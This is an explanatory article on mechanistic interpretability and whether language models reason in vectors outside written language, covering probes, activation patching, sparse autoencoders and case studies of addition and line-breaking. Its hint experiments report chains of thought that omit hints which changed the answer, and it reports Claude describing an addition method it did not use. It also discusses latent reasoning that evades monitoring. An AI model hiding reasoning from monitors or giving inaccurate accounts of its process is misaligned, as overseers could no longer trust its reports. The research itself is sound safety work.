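# Do language models reason without language? Internal representations and the tests of whether they can be interpreted

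## The hypothesis, and what would count as a test of it

A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. To make each prediction, the network computes with vectors, which are long lists of numbers. Many models also write out intermediate steps before they answer, and safety researchers read those steps hoping to catch faulty or deceptive reasoning early. This works only if the steps accurately and fully reflect the model's reasoning. One hypothesis is that they leave some of it out, because part of the reasoning happens in the vectors, in a form that belongs to no human language. If so, researchers would need to work out what the vectors mean to check that part. Mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies how networks compute their outputs, has tools for investigating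 this, but some of them give misleading results in known ways.

### How a transformer gets from text to the next word

Nearly every current language model is a transformer, a network design from 2017. A transformer first cuts its input into tokens, which are pieces of text from a fixed vocabulary. A common word is usually one token, and a rarer one takes several. For example, "Colosseum" takes four tokens in Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, *PatchLens*, 2026). The model looks up a vector, typically thousands of numbers long, for each token and passes the vectors through a stack of layers.

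Each layer makes two additions to the vector at each position in the text. An attention module brings in information from the same and earlier positions, never from later ones. A multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that works on one position at a time, then transforms the result. Leaving out some rescaling, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the sum for layer ℓ as

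h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention(h(ℓ−1)) + MLP(h′(ℓ)),

where h′(ℓ) is the vector after attention has made its addition. Researchers call this running vector, which every layer reads from and adds to, the residual stream. An activation is the list of numbers that the model holds at one layer for one position. After the last layer, an "unembedding" step turns the activation into a score for every token in the vocabulary and the scores into probabilities, and the program picks a token. That completes one forward pass. To get another token, the program appends the new one to the input and runs the model again.

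Within a forward pass, information moves only from lower layers to higher ones. A position can read what earlier positions held one layer down, but results from the top layer can't return to the bottom, so the number of layers limits how many steps can run in sequence. A chain of thought lifts that limit because the tokens the model writes re-enter at the lowest layer, and the next pass can start from them. Asked for 17 × 24, for example, a model may first write that 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 68, then use those results in later passes. The essay *Reflections on Neuralese* describes this as a gain in serial depth.

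The written token is a narrow channel, though. Quanta Magazine (2025) describes what happens in GPT-2, an early OpenAI model: a vector with endlessly many possible values turns into one of about 50,000 tokens. A choice among 50,000 carries less than 16 bits, while the vector behind it has 768 numbers even in the smallest GPT-2. Latent reasoning models feed the vector itself back in place of the token, which makes them hard to monitor, as Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) note in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*

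### Three readings of the hypothesis

Under the weak reading, some reasoning never appears in the text. For short computations this is close to undeniable, because a model that answers "408" at once has either remembered the product or computed it in its layers. Two-step questions are a better example because a single remembered fact does not answer them. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tests this by prompting for a birth year that the model can reach only through a second person and must give immediately. Most of the models stayed near random guessing. Only transformers with 8 billion parameters, after training on a trillion tokens, got about half the answers right, and adding 500 tokens of background text removed most of their advantage. Models of that size can therefore do some two-step reasoning silently, but the ability is fragile. The largest commercial models are much bigger, and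 this result does not establish their limits.

The middle reading adds that the content of this reasoning belongs to no human language, although people can describe it. *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by Engels and colleagues that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle in activation space, and the months in another, and use these circles in calendar arithmetic. A model can then count three days on from Friday by moving around the circle. A position on a circle is not a word in English or Chinese, but most people can follow the idea easily. Similarly, pocket calculators work in binary voltages, and engineers understand them completely. Reasoning that is not in words can therefore still be understandable.

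On the strong reading, some of the content has no usable human description. Pierucci and colleagues, who give the fullest statement of this idea, use "xeno-representation" for a distinction that a model represents and uses but for which people have no adequate concept. Researchers might locate one, switch it on and off and measure the effects, and still be unable to explain what it stands for. For example, a direction in activation space might be active on certain recipes, court rulings and lines of Python, and removing it might reliably change the model's next word, yet nobody could say what those texts have in common.

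Pierucci and colleagues argue in part that the possible properties of an idealised space of internal states outnumber the descriptions anyone could write in finitely many symbols. This is correct but proves little, since the same is true of the positions of a pendulum, and physicists describe pendulums well enough. The important question is whether trained models use any of the indescribable properties, which they leave open as an empirical matter. They caution that the lack of clear examples is not very reassuring, because many methods start from a human label, such as refusal or sentiment, and so mostly study cases where the model's categories overlap with ours. *Reflections on Neuralese* raises a more modest worry, that tokens cover the space of vectors so thinly that most vectors may have no compact and faithful wording. Vectors that need a long wording would still fall under the middle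 reading.

### Planted hints

Some of the most direct evidence for the weak reading comes from experiments that add a hint to a question and check whether the chain of thought mentions it. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran one on 12 reasoning models with publicly available weights, adapting a design from Chen and colleagues (2025). Each model first answered 498 multiple-choice questions, 300 from a broad academic exam and 198 from a graduate-level science test. It then answered them again with a hint that pointed to a wrong option. The hints included claims that a Stanford professor favoured the option, that the model had chosen it in an earlier conversation, and that it came from a stolen answer key. Young counted a hint as influential if the model switched its answer to the hinted option.

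This happened 10,276 times across the five kinds of text hint. Claude Sonnet 4 judged that the chain of thought acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size explained almost none of the variation. Hints about an earlier conversation were acknowledged only 35.5% of the time, compared with 79.4% for the stolen answer key.

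The exact figures are somewhat uncertain. A second classification method, which combined keyword rules with a panel of three AI judges, gave an overall rate of 82.6%. Young also worded the hints more explicitly than Chen and colleagues had, which may have made models more likely to mention them. Some switches must also be due to chance, since any change to a prompt changes some answers and one in three wrong options is the hinted one. Chance would most affect the results for the earlier-conversation hints, which changed only 650 answers in about 6,000 runs, so their low rate may be partly an artefact.

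The result also depends on whether researchers check the reasoning as well as the final answer. In a keyword count over 10,506 answers influenced by a hint, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) found that 55.4% mentioned the hint in the reasoning but not in the final answer. A user who sees only the answer would miss those mentions, but they were in the text. Only 11.8% mentioned the hint in neither place, and these are the cases that bear on reasoning outside text. Even in these, the hint might have just raised the score of one answer letter, without any chain of deductions inside the network. The experiments show that the written steps can omit causes of an answer, but they don't show how much reasoning happens outside the text.

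### Where the word "neuralese" comes from

The term "neuralese" predates today's chat assistants. *Translating Neuralese* (Andreas, Dragan and Klein, 2017) used it for the messages that pairs of small networks learned to exchange in cooperative games. In one game, each network drives a car and must reach its goal without hitting the other car, which it cannot see. At every step, each network sends the other a vector of 64 numbers. Training rewards success in the game but doesn't specify what the numbers should mean. They might encode a car's coordinates, or only that the car is about to enter an intersection.

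Machine translation normally learns from parallel texts, and none exist for such a language, so Andreas and colleagues defined meaning through belief instead. A listener in situation x who receives message z forms a belief about what the speaker is seeing, which is a probability p(s | z, x) for each possible speaker state s. Two messages mean the same if they produce the same belief in every situation where they occur. To compute these beliefs, the researchers needed to know which vectors the networks send in which states, and which words people use when they play the same game. They then used Bayes' rule to turn the probability of a message given a state into the probability of a state given a message. They translated each vector as the phrase whose beliefs are closest to the vector's on average. They measured closeness with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical distributions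 and grows as they differ.

An example from the same paper shows that the criterion preserves the listener's beliefs, even when a different translation would lead to better actions. One language has a name for each of three shapes, and another has only "few" and "many", for the number of sides. Two of the shapes, one of them a hexagon, have many sides. After "hexagon", a listener is certain of the shape. After "many", the listener gives the hexagon a probability of one half, if the shapes are equally common, so the divergence is log 2, or about 0.69. After "few", the probability is zero and the divergence is infinite. "Hexagon" therefore translates as "many". But if the listener had to pull a lever according to the shape's size, and the hexagon and the few-sided shape were large while the other was small, translating "hexagon" as "few" would lead the listener to the right lever every time,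 but with a false belief about the shape. Andreas and colleagues chose to match beliefs because they wanted people to understand the networks as well as cooperate with them. They also proved that if the divergence is at most D, a rational listener loses at most √(2D) in expected reward, on a scale from 0 to 1.

The method did well on simple games about colours and birds but only modestly on the driving game, where a simulated human listener had to pick the speaker's true state out of two. The listener was right 57% of the time with translated neuralese, 50% with random translations and 77% with messages from people.

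The criterion has limits that matter for language models. It always returns the nearest phrase on its list, even when none is close. It also needs a world whose states researchers can sample, which a model that reads arbitrary text does not have. *Reflections on Neuralese* adds that a translator can recover the situation behind a message but miss the intention, so a plan to write secure code and a plan to sabotage it could both be translated as the request for secure code.

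A bad translation does not prove that a message is untranslatable. In *Neural Babel*, a small later project, two networks exchanged vectors of 12 numbers about which objects fit a rule such as "red and circle", and the listener was right 99.56% of the time. A third network, trained to put the vectors into words, got the whole rule right in 38% of cases. Only 61% of its outputs were well-formed rules, but 71% of those picked out the correct objects. Much of the failure therefore came from the translator.

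In its broad sense, neuralese is any information that a network passes on in its own vectors rather than in human language. Some writers on AI safety now use the word more narrowly. *Hidden Reasoning in LLMs* reserves it for reasoning of arbitrary depth in vectors, which requires a network that loops. Looping is at the centre of the public dispute over OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

### The basic tools

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a property from a model's activations. They collect activations from many inputs, label each one with the property, such as past or present tense, and fit a weight for every number in the activation vector so that the weighted sum predicts the label. High accuracy on new inputs means that the activations contain the information. However, a powerful probe may compute the property itself instead of reading it from the activations, or it may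 fit noise. Barez and colleagues therefore recommend simple probes, along with a control that Hewitt and Liang devised in 2019, in which researchers train the same kind of probe on random labels and measure how much worse it does.

In an intervention, researchers change an activation and record the effect on the output. Lincroft and colleagues explain the most common kind, activation patching, with two prompts. The model completes a sentence about where the Eiffel Tower stands with "Paris" and one about the Colosseum with "Rome". The experimenter runs the Colosseum prompt again, but replaces the activation at one layer and position with the one from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer becomes "Paris", that activation was enough to change the answer. Researchers can also add a direction to an activation, or remove one. To remove direction w from activation h, they subtract the part of h along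 w, which is (h·w / ‖w‖²) w.

The logit lens applies the unembedding step, which the model uses only after the last layer, to an activation from the middle. This gives a ranked list of words, roughly what the model would produce if it stopped there. The method is quick and needs no training, but it assumes that the middle layers use the same format as the last one, which may be false. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found that for BLOOM and OPT 125M, the top word was often just the input token in more than half the layers. The paper's tuned lens learns a correction for each layer. Even a sensible-looking list can differ from an activation's effect. In one example from Lincroft and colleagues, the lens ranks "France" first and "Paris" third for an activation at "Tower", but patching that activation into the Colosseum prompt yields "Paris".

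Sparse autoencoders deal with a different difficulty, which is that single neurons rarely stand for single things. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, describe a neuron in a small model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Their explanation is that the network packs more properties into a layer than it has neurons, by giving each property its own direction across many neurons. A sparse autoencoder tries to recover those directions, or features. It learns to rewrite each activation x as

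x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …,

where b is a constant vector, the d's are directions from a large dictionary and the f's measure how strongly each feature is present. A penalty during training keeps nearly all the f's at zero for any given input. Bricken and colleagues split a layer of 512 neurons into 4,096 features this way, after training on 8 billion activations. The dictionary comes without labels, so a person or another AI system still has to work out what each feature means. Nor does a good reconstruction prove that the model computes with these particular pieces, and Bricken and colleagues stay neutral on whether features are the network's real parts or a convenient description of it.

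### Four tests, from weakest to strongest

The weakest test is whether a piece of information can be decoded from an activation. Information can pass this test even if the network doesn't use it. For example, suppose a toy network receives two numbers, a and b, and has to output a. Its middle layer holds a + b and a − b, and its last step takes half their sum, which is a. A probe that takes half their difference recovers b on every input. When a = 7 and b = 3, the middle layer holds 10 and 4, the probe returns 3, and the network outputs 7. If we add 5 to the first value in the layer and subtract 5 from the second, the layer holds 15 and −1. The probe then returns 8, but the output is still 7, so the output doesn't depend on the value the probe decodes.

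Real models do this as well. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) showed that probes reliably recover linguistic properties from models that cannot use those properties for their task. In one experiment in *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), on trials where the model answered wrongly, a probe on the last layer found the right answer 73.9% of the time, 37 times the chance rate. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) reports that in one model, Qwen3 14B, a probe-like method often recovered a term's broader category, but the directions it found only weakly affected the words the model predicted.

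Testing whether the model uses the information is harder and requires an intervention that changes only that information. In the toy network, raising only the first middle value by 2 changes a and b together. The probe moves from 3 to 4 and the output from 7 to 8, but this doesn't show that the output depends on b, because a changed too. A null result can also mislead. If a network keeps two copies of a positive number and outputs the larger, erasing one copy doesn't change the output, although the network uses both. Barez and colleagues give the same warning about real models, where redundant pathways are common. A model may also use information that a probe fails to read, so a failed probe can't replace an intervention. In vision models that count objects, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found middle-layer activations that changed the count when patched, though probes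 could read little from them.

A stronger test checks whether the model follows a specific algorithm, not just whether it uses some information. Suppose the claim is that a model answers the two-step birth-year question by first finding the second person and then looking up that person's birth year. The experimenter replaces the activation that supposedly holds the second person with one from a question about somebody else. If the claim is right, the output should change to that other person's birth year. Any change in the output would show that the model uses the activation, but this test requires the predicted year, repeatedly. Real explanations seldom pass it in full. Barez and colleagues estimate that a typical circuit (a traced set of interacting parts) accounts for 60 to 80% of the variation in a behaviour.

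The strongest test is whether the account predicts behaviour on inputs that nobody used in building it. Barez and colleagues suggest measuring how often people correctly predict the model's behaviour with the explanation, then subtracting how often they do so without it. Prediction is the strongest test only when the account has also passed the other tests, because someone could predict a model's answers from statistics alone, without knowing anything about its internal workings.

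The three readings need different amounts of this evidence. The weak reading needs only an intermediate result that the model uses and never writes down. The middle reading also needs a description that matches the model's algorithm and predicts new cases. The strong reading is harder to establish, because its evidence would be a feature that clearly affects the output while every description of it fails to predict when it will be active. That failure might come from the model or from the people and tools describing it, and a better description could later overturn the evidence.

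## How language models add numbers

Addition is a useful first case because people know the right answer and several ways of getting it. There are only 10,000 ordered pairs of numbers from 0 to 99, so researchers can run a model on all of them. A model that answers "36+59=" with "95" straight away has to do any calculation in its activations. In early 2025, two research groups published detailed accounts of that calculation, one based on how models represent numbers and the other on how features influence each other.

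### Numbers on a helix

The idea that a language model might add numbers by using angles came from research on a much smaller network. In 2023 Nanda and colleagues analyzed a one-layer transformer that had learned modular addition, where numbers wrap around as they do on a clock, so five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that the network placed numbers around several circles and added them by adding their angles on each circle. Researchers now call this the Clock algorithm.

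Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, looked for the same method in three models that had learned from general text. GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B, which have 6 to 8 billion parameters each, got 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% of the 10,000 sums right. The researchers gave GPT-J the numbers from 0 to 360 and looked for repeating patterns in its early activations. The clearest ones repeated every 2, 5 and 10 numbers. Among the numbers below 100, one direction also grew steadily with size. They added a period of 100, partly because we count in tens, and arrived at this formula for the activation at a number a:

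helix(a) = C × [a, cos(2πa/2), sin(2πa/2), cos(2πa/5), sin(2πa/5), cos(2πa/10), sin(2πa/10), cos(2πa/100), sin(2πa/100)]

The matrix C, fitted to the model's activations, converts the nine values in brackets into a full activation. Each cosine and sine pair gives a point on a circle, at an angle of 360 × a/T degrees for period T. The first value, a itself, stretches the circles into a helix.

To add 36 and 59, the Clock algorithm adds their angles on each circle. On the circle with period 10, 36 is at 216 degrees and 59 is at 324. The total is 540 degrees, a full turn plus 180, and 180 degrees is the position of every number that ends in 5. On the circle with period 100, the angles are 129.6 and 212.4 degrees, which add up to 342, the position of 95.

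With the period-100 circle alone, a little noise would spoil the answer, because 95 is only 3.6 degrees from 94 and 96. Neighbouring digits are 36 degrees apart on the period-10 circle, and odd and even numbers are on opposite sides of the period-2 circle. Kantamneni and Tegmark also tried adding numbers along the best-fitting straight line through GPT-J's activations. The line fitted almost perfectly, but for answers up to 100 this method got fewer than 20% of sums right, while GPT-J got more than 80%.

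A network that represents numbers as cosines and sines can't add the angles directly, but it could use the trigonometric identity cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y. For the period-10 example, this gives (−0.81 × 0.81) − (−0.59 × −0.59), or about −1, the cosine of 180 degrees. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that models do something like this, but they could not isolate the step.

"Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" tests whether GPT-J uses the helix when it adds. The researchers ran the model on a sum with the wrong first number, replaced the activation at that number with the helix formula's version of the activation for the right number, and measured how much the right answer's score rose. At the best layer, it rose by 7.21, about 86% of the 8.34 rise they got with the real activation. A general-purpose summary of the activation with the same number of dimensions raised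 the score by 6.13. When they shuffled the numbers before fitting the helix, it no longer had a causal effect, which suggests that the formula isn't so flexible that it could fit any data.

In GPT-J, attention, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copies the two helices to the last position in the prompt. MLPs in layers 14 to 18 then build the helix of the sum, and MLPs in layers 19 to 27 convert it into scores for possible answers. About 1% of the neurons are enough to complete 80% of prompts. When the researchers replaced the inputs to those neurons with values from a helix-based formula, the model kept roughly 75% of that performance.

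The account also partly explains GPT-J's mistakes. Of its wrong numerical answers, 45.7% were exactly 10 too low and 27.9% were exactly 10 too high, so in both cases the last digit was right. Missed carries don't seem to explain the answers that were 10 too low, because these were not significantly more common when the last digits added up to 10 or more. Kantamneni and Tegmark attribute the errors to the final stage, which raises the scores of the right answer and of the numbers 10 above and below it.

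### The neurons that do the adding

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, narrowed the missing step to 28 neurons in layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B, about 0.2% of that layer's MLP neurons. The neurons form groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Within a group, each neuron adds a small vector to the activation, and together these vectors point to the sum's angle on that group's circle. Switching off all 28 neurons cut accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%. Switching off all the other neurons in that MLP instead left accuracy at 86%. Most of that loss came from sums of two large numbers, so the set of 28 probably lacks some neurons with long periods.

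Two of the 28 neurons track whether the sum is odd or even. Switching off only these two moved probability from the right answer to neighbouring numbers. The helix account predicts this, since the short periods separate nearby numbers.

Llama uses the same neurons for calendar arithmetic. It arranges months and weekdays in circles, but it doesn't add by moving around them. To find the month six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, and later layers convert 14 into February. Feucht and colleagues tested this by moving part of the activation from a month question into an ordinary addition prompt. The patched prompt produced the predicted sum, such as 14, in more than 60% of cases (counting answers that were exactly 100 too high), and it never produced a month. If the model had already worked out "February", the prompt should have produced a month, or perhaps a 2. The method even worked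 on questions that Llama got wrong. For "twenty months after October", for instance, the sum of 30 could be present even though Llama named the wrong month.

This is better evidence than a clear circle on a plot, because the model had a circle of months that a probe could find but used a different circle to add. However, Feucht and colleagues studied only one model and did not work out how it turns 14 into February.

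### Parallel paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. The researchers used attribution graphs, a method described in the companion paper *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), and did not assume any formula for numbers.

The method starts with a cross-layer transcoder. Like a sparse autoencoder, it has only a few features active at a time, but it is trained to reproduce what the MLPs add to the residual stream. The transcoder for Haiku has 30 million features. For a given prompt, the method replaces the MLPs with the transcoder, keeps the original attention patterns fixed and adds an error term wherever the transcoder's output differs from the MLPs' output. The resulting model gives exactly the same output as Haiku on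 that prompt.

With attention fixed, each feature's input is a sum of contributions from earlier features. Each contribution is the earlier feature's activity multiplied by a weight, and the graph shows it as an arrow. A full graph can have millions of arrows, so the researchers remove the less important parts. This typically cuts the number of features and other nodes to a tenth and loses about 20% of the behaviour the graph explains. They then label the remaining features and group similar ones by hand. For addition, they could plot each feature's activity on all 10,000 sums, which makes labelling much more reliable.

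For 36 + 59, the graph shows two main paths in parallel. One estimates the answer. Features for numbers near 36 and near 60 feed into a feature for sums near 92. The other computes the last digit. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 feed into a "lookup table" feature for that pair, which activates features for sums ending in 5. The two paths then combine to give 95.

This works without a separate carrying step because the number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. The estimate only has to be within 5 of the true sum. An estimate of 89 would lead to 85, which has the right last digit but is 10 too low, like many of GPT-J's errors.

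The model needs the lookup step because no feature can detect "the sum is 5" directly from the two numbers. A feature becomes active when the sum of its inputs is high enough, so its total input for 1 + 4 plus its total input for 2 + 3 must equal its total input for 1 + 3 plus its total input for 2 + 4. If it is active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, it must also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, neither of which makes 5.

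Ameisen and colleagues tested the graph by reversing the activity of groups of features in Haiku itself. Suppressing the last-digit features for either number shut down the last-digit path and left the size estimate mostly intact. Suppressing the size features had the opposite effect. When they suppressed the features for "ends in 6", Haiku answered 98, as if both numbers ended in 9. By the same logic, suppressing "ends in 9" should have given 92, but Haiku answered 91. The evidence that the paths are separate is therefore stronger than the evidence for the exact effect of each feature.

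A test on quite different text is more convincing. The feature for 6 + 9 is also active in academic citations. In one citation of the journal *Polymer*, for example, the volume number is 36 and the year before the journal's first volume was 1959, so the model predicts 1995 as the publication year. The citation contains no plus sign or instruction to add. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the 6 + 9 feature with the one for 9 + 9, the prediction changed to 1998. Their description of the feature, which they had based on ordinary sums, correctly predicted the new final digit in the citation.

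The two studies are more compatible than they look. A slightly imprecise position on the period-100 circle gives a number's approximate size, and a position on the period-10 circle gives its last digit. Ameisen and colleagues describe their features as high- and low-precision versions of the Clock method. However, some of Haiku's features, such as one for answers that begin with 9, are not well described by circles.

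### Claude's explanation of its own method

When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude how it had got 95, it replied that it had added the ones to make 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. Schools teach this method, but the graph shows a different one. The researchers also traced the answer within this conversation, in case the different prompt had changed the method, and found the same features.

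Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch between Claude's explanation and its method to the way models learn. Claude learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, but it learned to add because training adjusted its weights until its answers were right, and that process did not require the explanation to match the method. Claude may have no access to the method it used, so its explanation need not be a lie. The explanation is also partly right, since the lookup feature does combine 6 and 9. The evidence that Claude does not carry is weaker than the evidence for the two paths, because attribution graphs are incomplete and may have missed a carry step.

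This example shows that a fluent, correct and sensible explanation can describe a method the model did not use. It is only one question to one model, so it doesn't show that models can never report on their internal states. Later experiments on introspection test that more directly.

The steps a model writes out can affect its answer if they come before it. Claude's explanation came after its answer, so it could not have affected the result. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) had Olmo-3-7B write out its steps and then blocked the model's attention to particular passages. In the fully trained version, blocking statements about carries changed later predictions more than blocking random passages did.

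### Carries and longer sums

The nearest-number trick works for two-digit sums, but it would need an impossibly precise estimate for ten-digit ones. Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied how Qwen3-4B adds three ten-digit numbers in *The Shape of Addition*. The model writes the answer from left to right, so it must account for the carry into a column before writing the columns to the right.

Some researchers propose that the model estimates a continuous quantity, the "carry potential", for each column. This is the sum of the digits in the next column to the right divided by 10, plus the sum of the column after that divided by 100, and so on. The whole-number part is the carry. In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens column adds up to 14 and the ones column to 11, so the potential for the hundreds column is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51 and the carry is 1. If the true value is 0.98 and noise raises the estimate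 to 1.02, the model carries a 1 that it shouldn't, and the digit is off by one.

In the final layer, activations line up in order of this quantity, and most errors lie in the gaps between digits, where the theory predicts them. This evidence is mainly about what can be decoded and which errors occur, so it doesn't prove that the model computes the potential this way.

The errors of larger models fit the same pattern. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) found that all the frontier models it tested did badly on sufficiently long additions. Between 62.9% and 92.4% of the errors by GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro came from either misaligning the two numbers or making a wrong carry in a column that added up to 9 or 10, where the carry potential is near 1.

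Attempts to control the carry directly have mostly failed. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) found separate circuits for ones, tens and hundreds, but changing the tens circuit so that it should produce a carry did not properly update the hundreds. In Olmo, Dalton's probes could read the carry, so the carry passes the weakest of the four tests. Dalton also tried to flip the carry in 64 pairs of sums where this should change exactly one digit. A method that learns which part of an activation to swap produced the predicted answer in 12.5% of cases in the fully trained model. Replacing whole activations just before the model's written calculation for that column never produced the predicted answer.

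*MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, tested whether swapping activations could locate a "carry the one" variable in Llama. The swaps seemed to locate one in the middle layers when the paper compared sums with and without a carry, but they failed completely when it used random pairs of sums. Another difference between the chosen pairs may have produced the first result. Dalton points out that failed swaps are ambiguous too, because the researchers may have looked in the wrong place or the model may have no separate carry variable.

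### How complete the accounts are

Neither of the 2025 studies explains everything a model does when it adds. In GPT-J, the helix formula loses about a quarter of the performance at the level of neurons. It also works less well on some other arithmetic, such as multiplying by 1.5, which suggests that models represent numbers in other ways too. The helix of the sum has a weaker effect in Llama3.1-8B than in the other two models, and Kantamneni and Tegmark think Llama may use additional methods.

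Haiku has no comparable percentage, because Ameisen and colleagues chose not to measure how much of the behaviour their simplified diagrams account for. Lindsey and colleagues say that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the successful graphs capture a small fraction of the mechanism. The graphs don't explain why attention moves information from one place to another. They also predict the effects of interventions much less accurately many layers later than in nearby layers.

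The transcoder might also reach the same output as the model through different steps. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, compares this to sorting algorithms, which produce the same list in different ways. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates the problem in a small logic network whose workings the researchers already knew. In that network, the transcoder replaced a chain of several steps with a sum of one-step shortcuts that gave the same results. A lookup feature in Haiku could conceivably replace a longer calculation in the same way. The interventions show that the feature affects the answer, but they can't rule this out.

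Human labels are another source of error. Ameisen and colleagues report making many mistakes when they labelled addition features from ordinary text examples. For instance, they mislabelled a feature for 6 + 9 as a feature for sums ending in 5, because a 5 usually came next. They caught these errors only because they could check every possible sum, which nobody can do for a feature related to something like refusing a request.

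Addition supports the weak reading about as firmly as any case could, because models compute estimates, last digits and intermediate sums that they use but never write down. It also supports the middle reading, at least for small numbers, because an angle on a period-10 circle has a short mathematical description that predicts what happens when researchers change the angle.

These results don't support the strong reading. The unexplained part might contain something people have no concept for, but missing neurons, imprecise formulas and imperfect tools are simpler explanations. Addition is also a poor place to look for such a thing, because mathematicians understood circles, remainders and carries long before anyone studied language models.

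## How Claude 3.5 Haiku counts characters to break a line

Old emails, court rulings and source code often have a maximum line width, and a model that continues such a text has to predict where each line ends. Unlike an addition prompt, which states the numbers to add, the text doesn't state the quantities this prediction depends on. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku makes this prediction.

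In the paper's main example, a line can hold 50 characters. The current line reads "element with atomic number 13, also called", which is 42 characters long, so 8 are left. The next word, "aluminum", needs 9 with the space before it, so the model should predict a newline, the character that ends a line. If the atomic number is 50 instead of 13, the next word is "tin", which needs only 4 characters and fits.

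The model can't see how much room is left on a line because it receives only a sequence of tokens, with no lengths attached. It has to count the characters in the current line, infer the line width from earlier lines, subtract to find the remaining room, and compare that with the length of the word it would write next. When Gurnee and colleagues wrapped ordinary prose to widths from 15 to 150 characters, Haiku predicted newlines in the right places with high probability by the third line.

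### Building the count

The model counts characters mostly through attention. An attention module contains several heads that work in parallel. At each position, a head compares a "query" vector with a "key" vector from each position up to that point, and copies the most information from the positions where the two match best.

The vector for each token already reflects its length in characters. Five heads in the first layer combine these lengths into an estimate of how many characters the line contains so far. Each head attends to the last newline for a certain number of tokens and then spreads its attention over recent tokens. One of them switches after about four tokens. Before that, it pushes the estimate towards 5 to 20 characters, because so few tokens rarely take up more. By the time it stops attending to the newline altogether, the line contains about eight tokens, so its default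 estimate is 40 characters. It then lowers the estimate if the recent tokens are short and raises it if they are long.

The other heads switch at different points, so the heads' summed output is more precise than any single head's. Together, the five heads predict the count with an R² of 0.93, where 1 would be perfect. Eleven heads across the first two layers reach 0.97. Gurnee and colleagues left the MLPs out of this part of the account because attention affected the count about four times as much as the MLPs did.

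### Why the counts lie on a curve

After the second layer, a linear probe can read the character count from the activations with an R² of 0.985. The researchers averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150 and found that the averages trace a twisting curve rather than a straight line. Six directions account for 95% of the variation among these averages.

A curve has one dimension, because a single number is enough to locate any point along it. A coiled wire is one-dimensional in this sense, although it takes up three-dimensional space. Haiku's curve takes up about six dimensions, out of the thousands in a typical activation. Researchers call such curves and surfaces manifolds.

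A curve that bends back and forth can store the count in fewer than 150 dimensions, keeping neighbouring counts apart while all the vectors stay about the same length. On a straight line, the model would have to space the points widely to distinguish 41 from 42 despite noise, and 150 would then need a very long vector. Giving each count its own perpendicular direction would avoid the long vectors but use up 150 dimensions.

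Curves may also have a more general cause. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) derives them from how often words occur together in text, when those frequencies depend on a continuous quantity such as time. Finding a curve is therefore weak evidence that a model computes with it. The stronger evidence in Haiku is how its attention heads use the curve.

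### Comparing the count with the line width

Haiku stores the width of each earlier line at the newline that ends it, on a second curve much like the first. An attention head can then compare the current count with that width by taking a dot product, which multiplies the matching numbers in two vectors and adds the results.

This comparison would be useless if the model represented the character count and the line width as single numbers. Multiplying a count of 45 by a width of 50 gives 2,250, with 5 characters left on the line. Multiplying a count of 60 by a width of 100 gives 6,000, a larger result even though that line has 40 characters left.

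The comparison works on a circle. Suppose each character adds 2 degrees, so that a count of 42 is at 84 degrees and a width of 50 is at 100 degrees. The dot product of two vectors of length 1 is the cosine of the angle between them, so it is largest when they point the same way. If the head rotates every count forward by 16 degrees, a count of 42 lines up with a width of 50, and a count of 92 lines up with a width of 100. The head can therefore detect "8 characters left" at any width with one fixed rotation.

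A single slow circle distinguishes nearby counts poorly, though. At a count of 30, the rotated vector is only 24 degrees away from the width, and the dot product is still 0.91. On a faster circle, with 12 degrees per character, the same gap in characters gives a dot product of −0.81. Like the number helix, Haiku's curve is close to a combination of slow and fast circles. The circles capture at most 10% less of the curve's variation than the best possible set of the same number of directions.

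Gurnee and colleagues found attention heads that perform this rotation and called them boundary heads. In the residual stream, the directions for counts and widths are weakly aligned, with a cosine of at most about 0.25. After a boundary head applies its query and key weights, the cosine rises to almost 1 for counts slightly below the width. A randomly chosen head in the same layer shows almost no such pattern.

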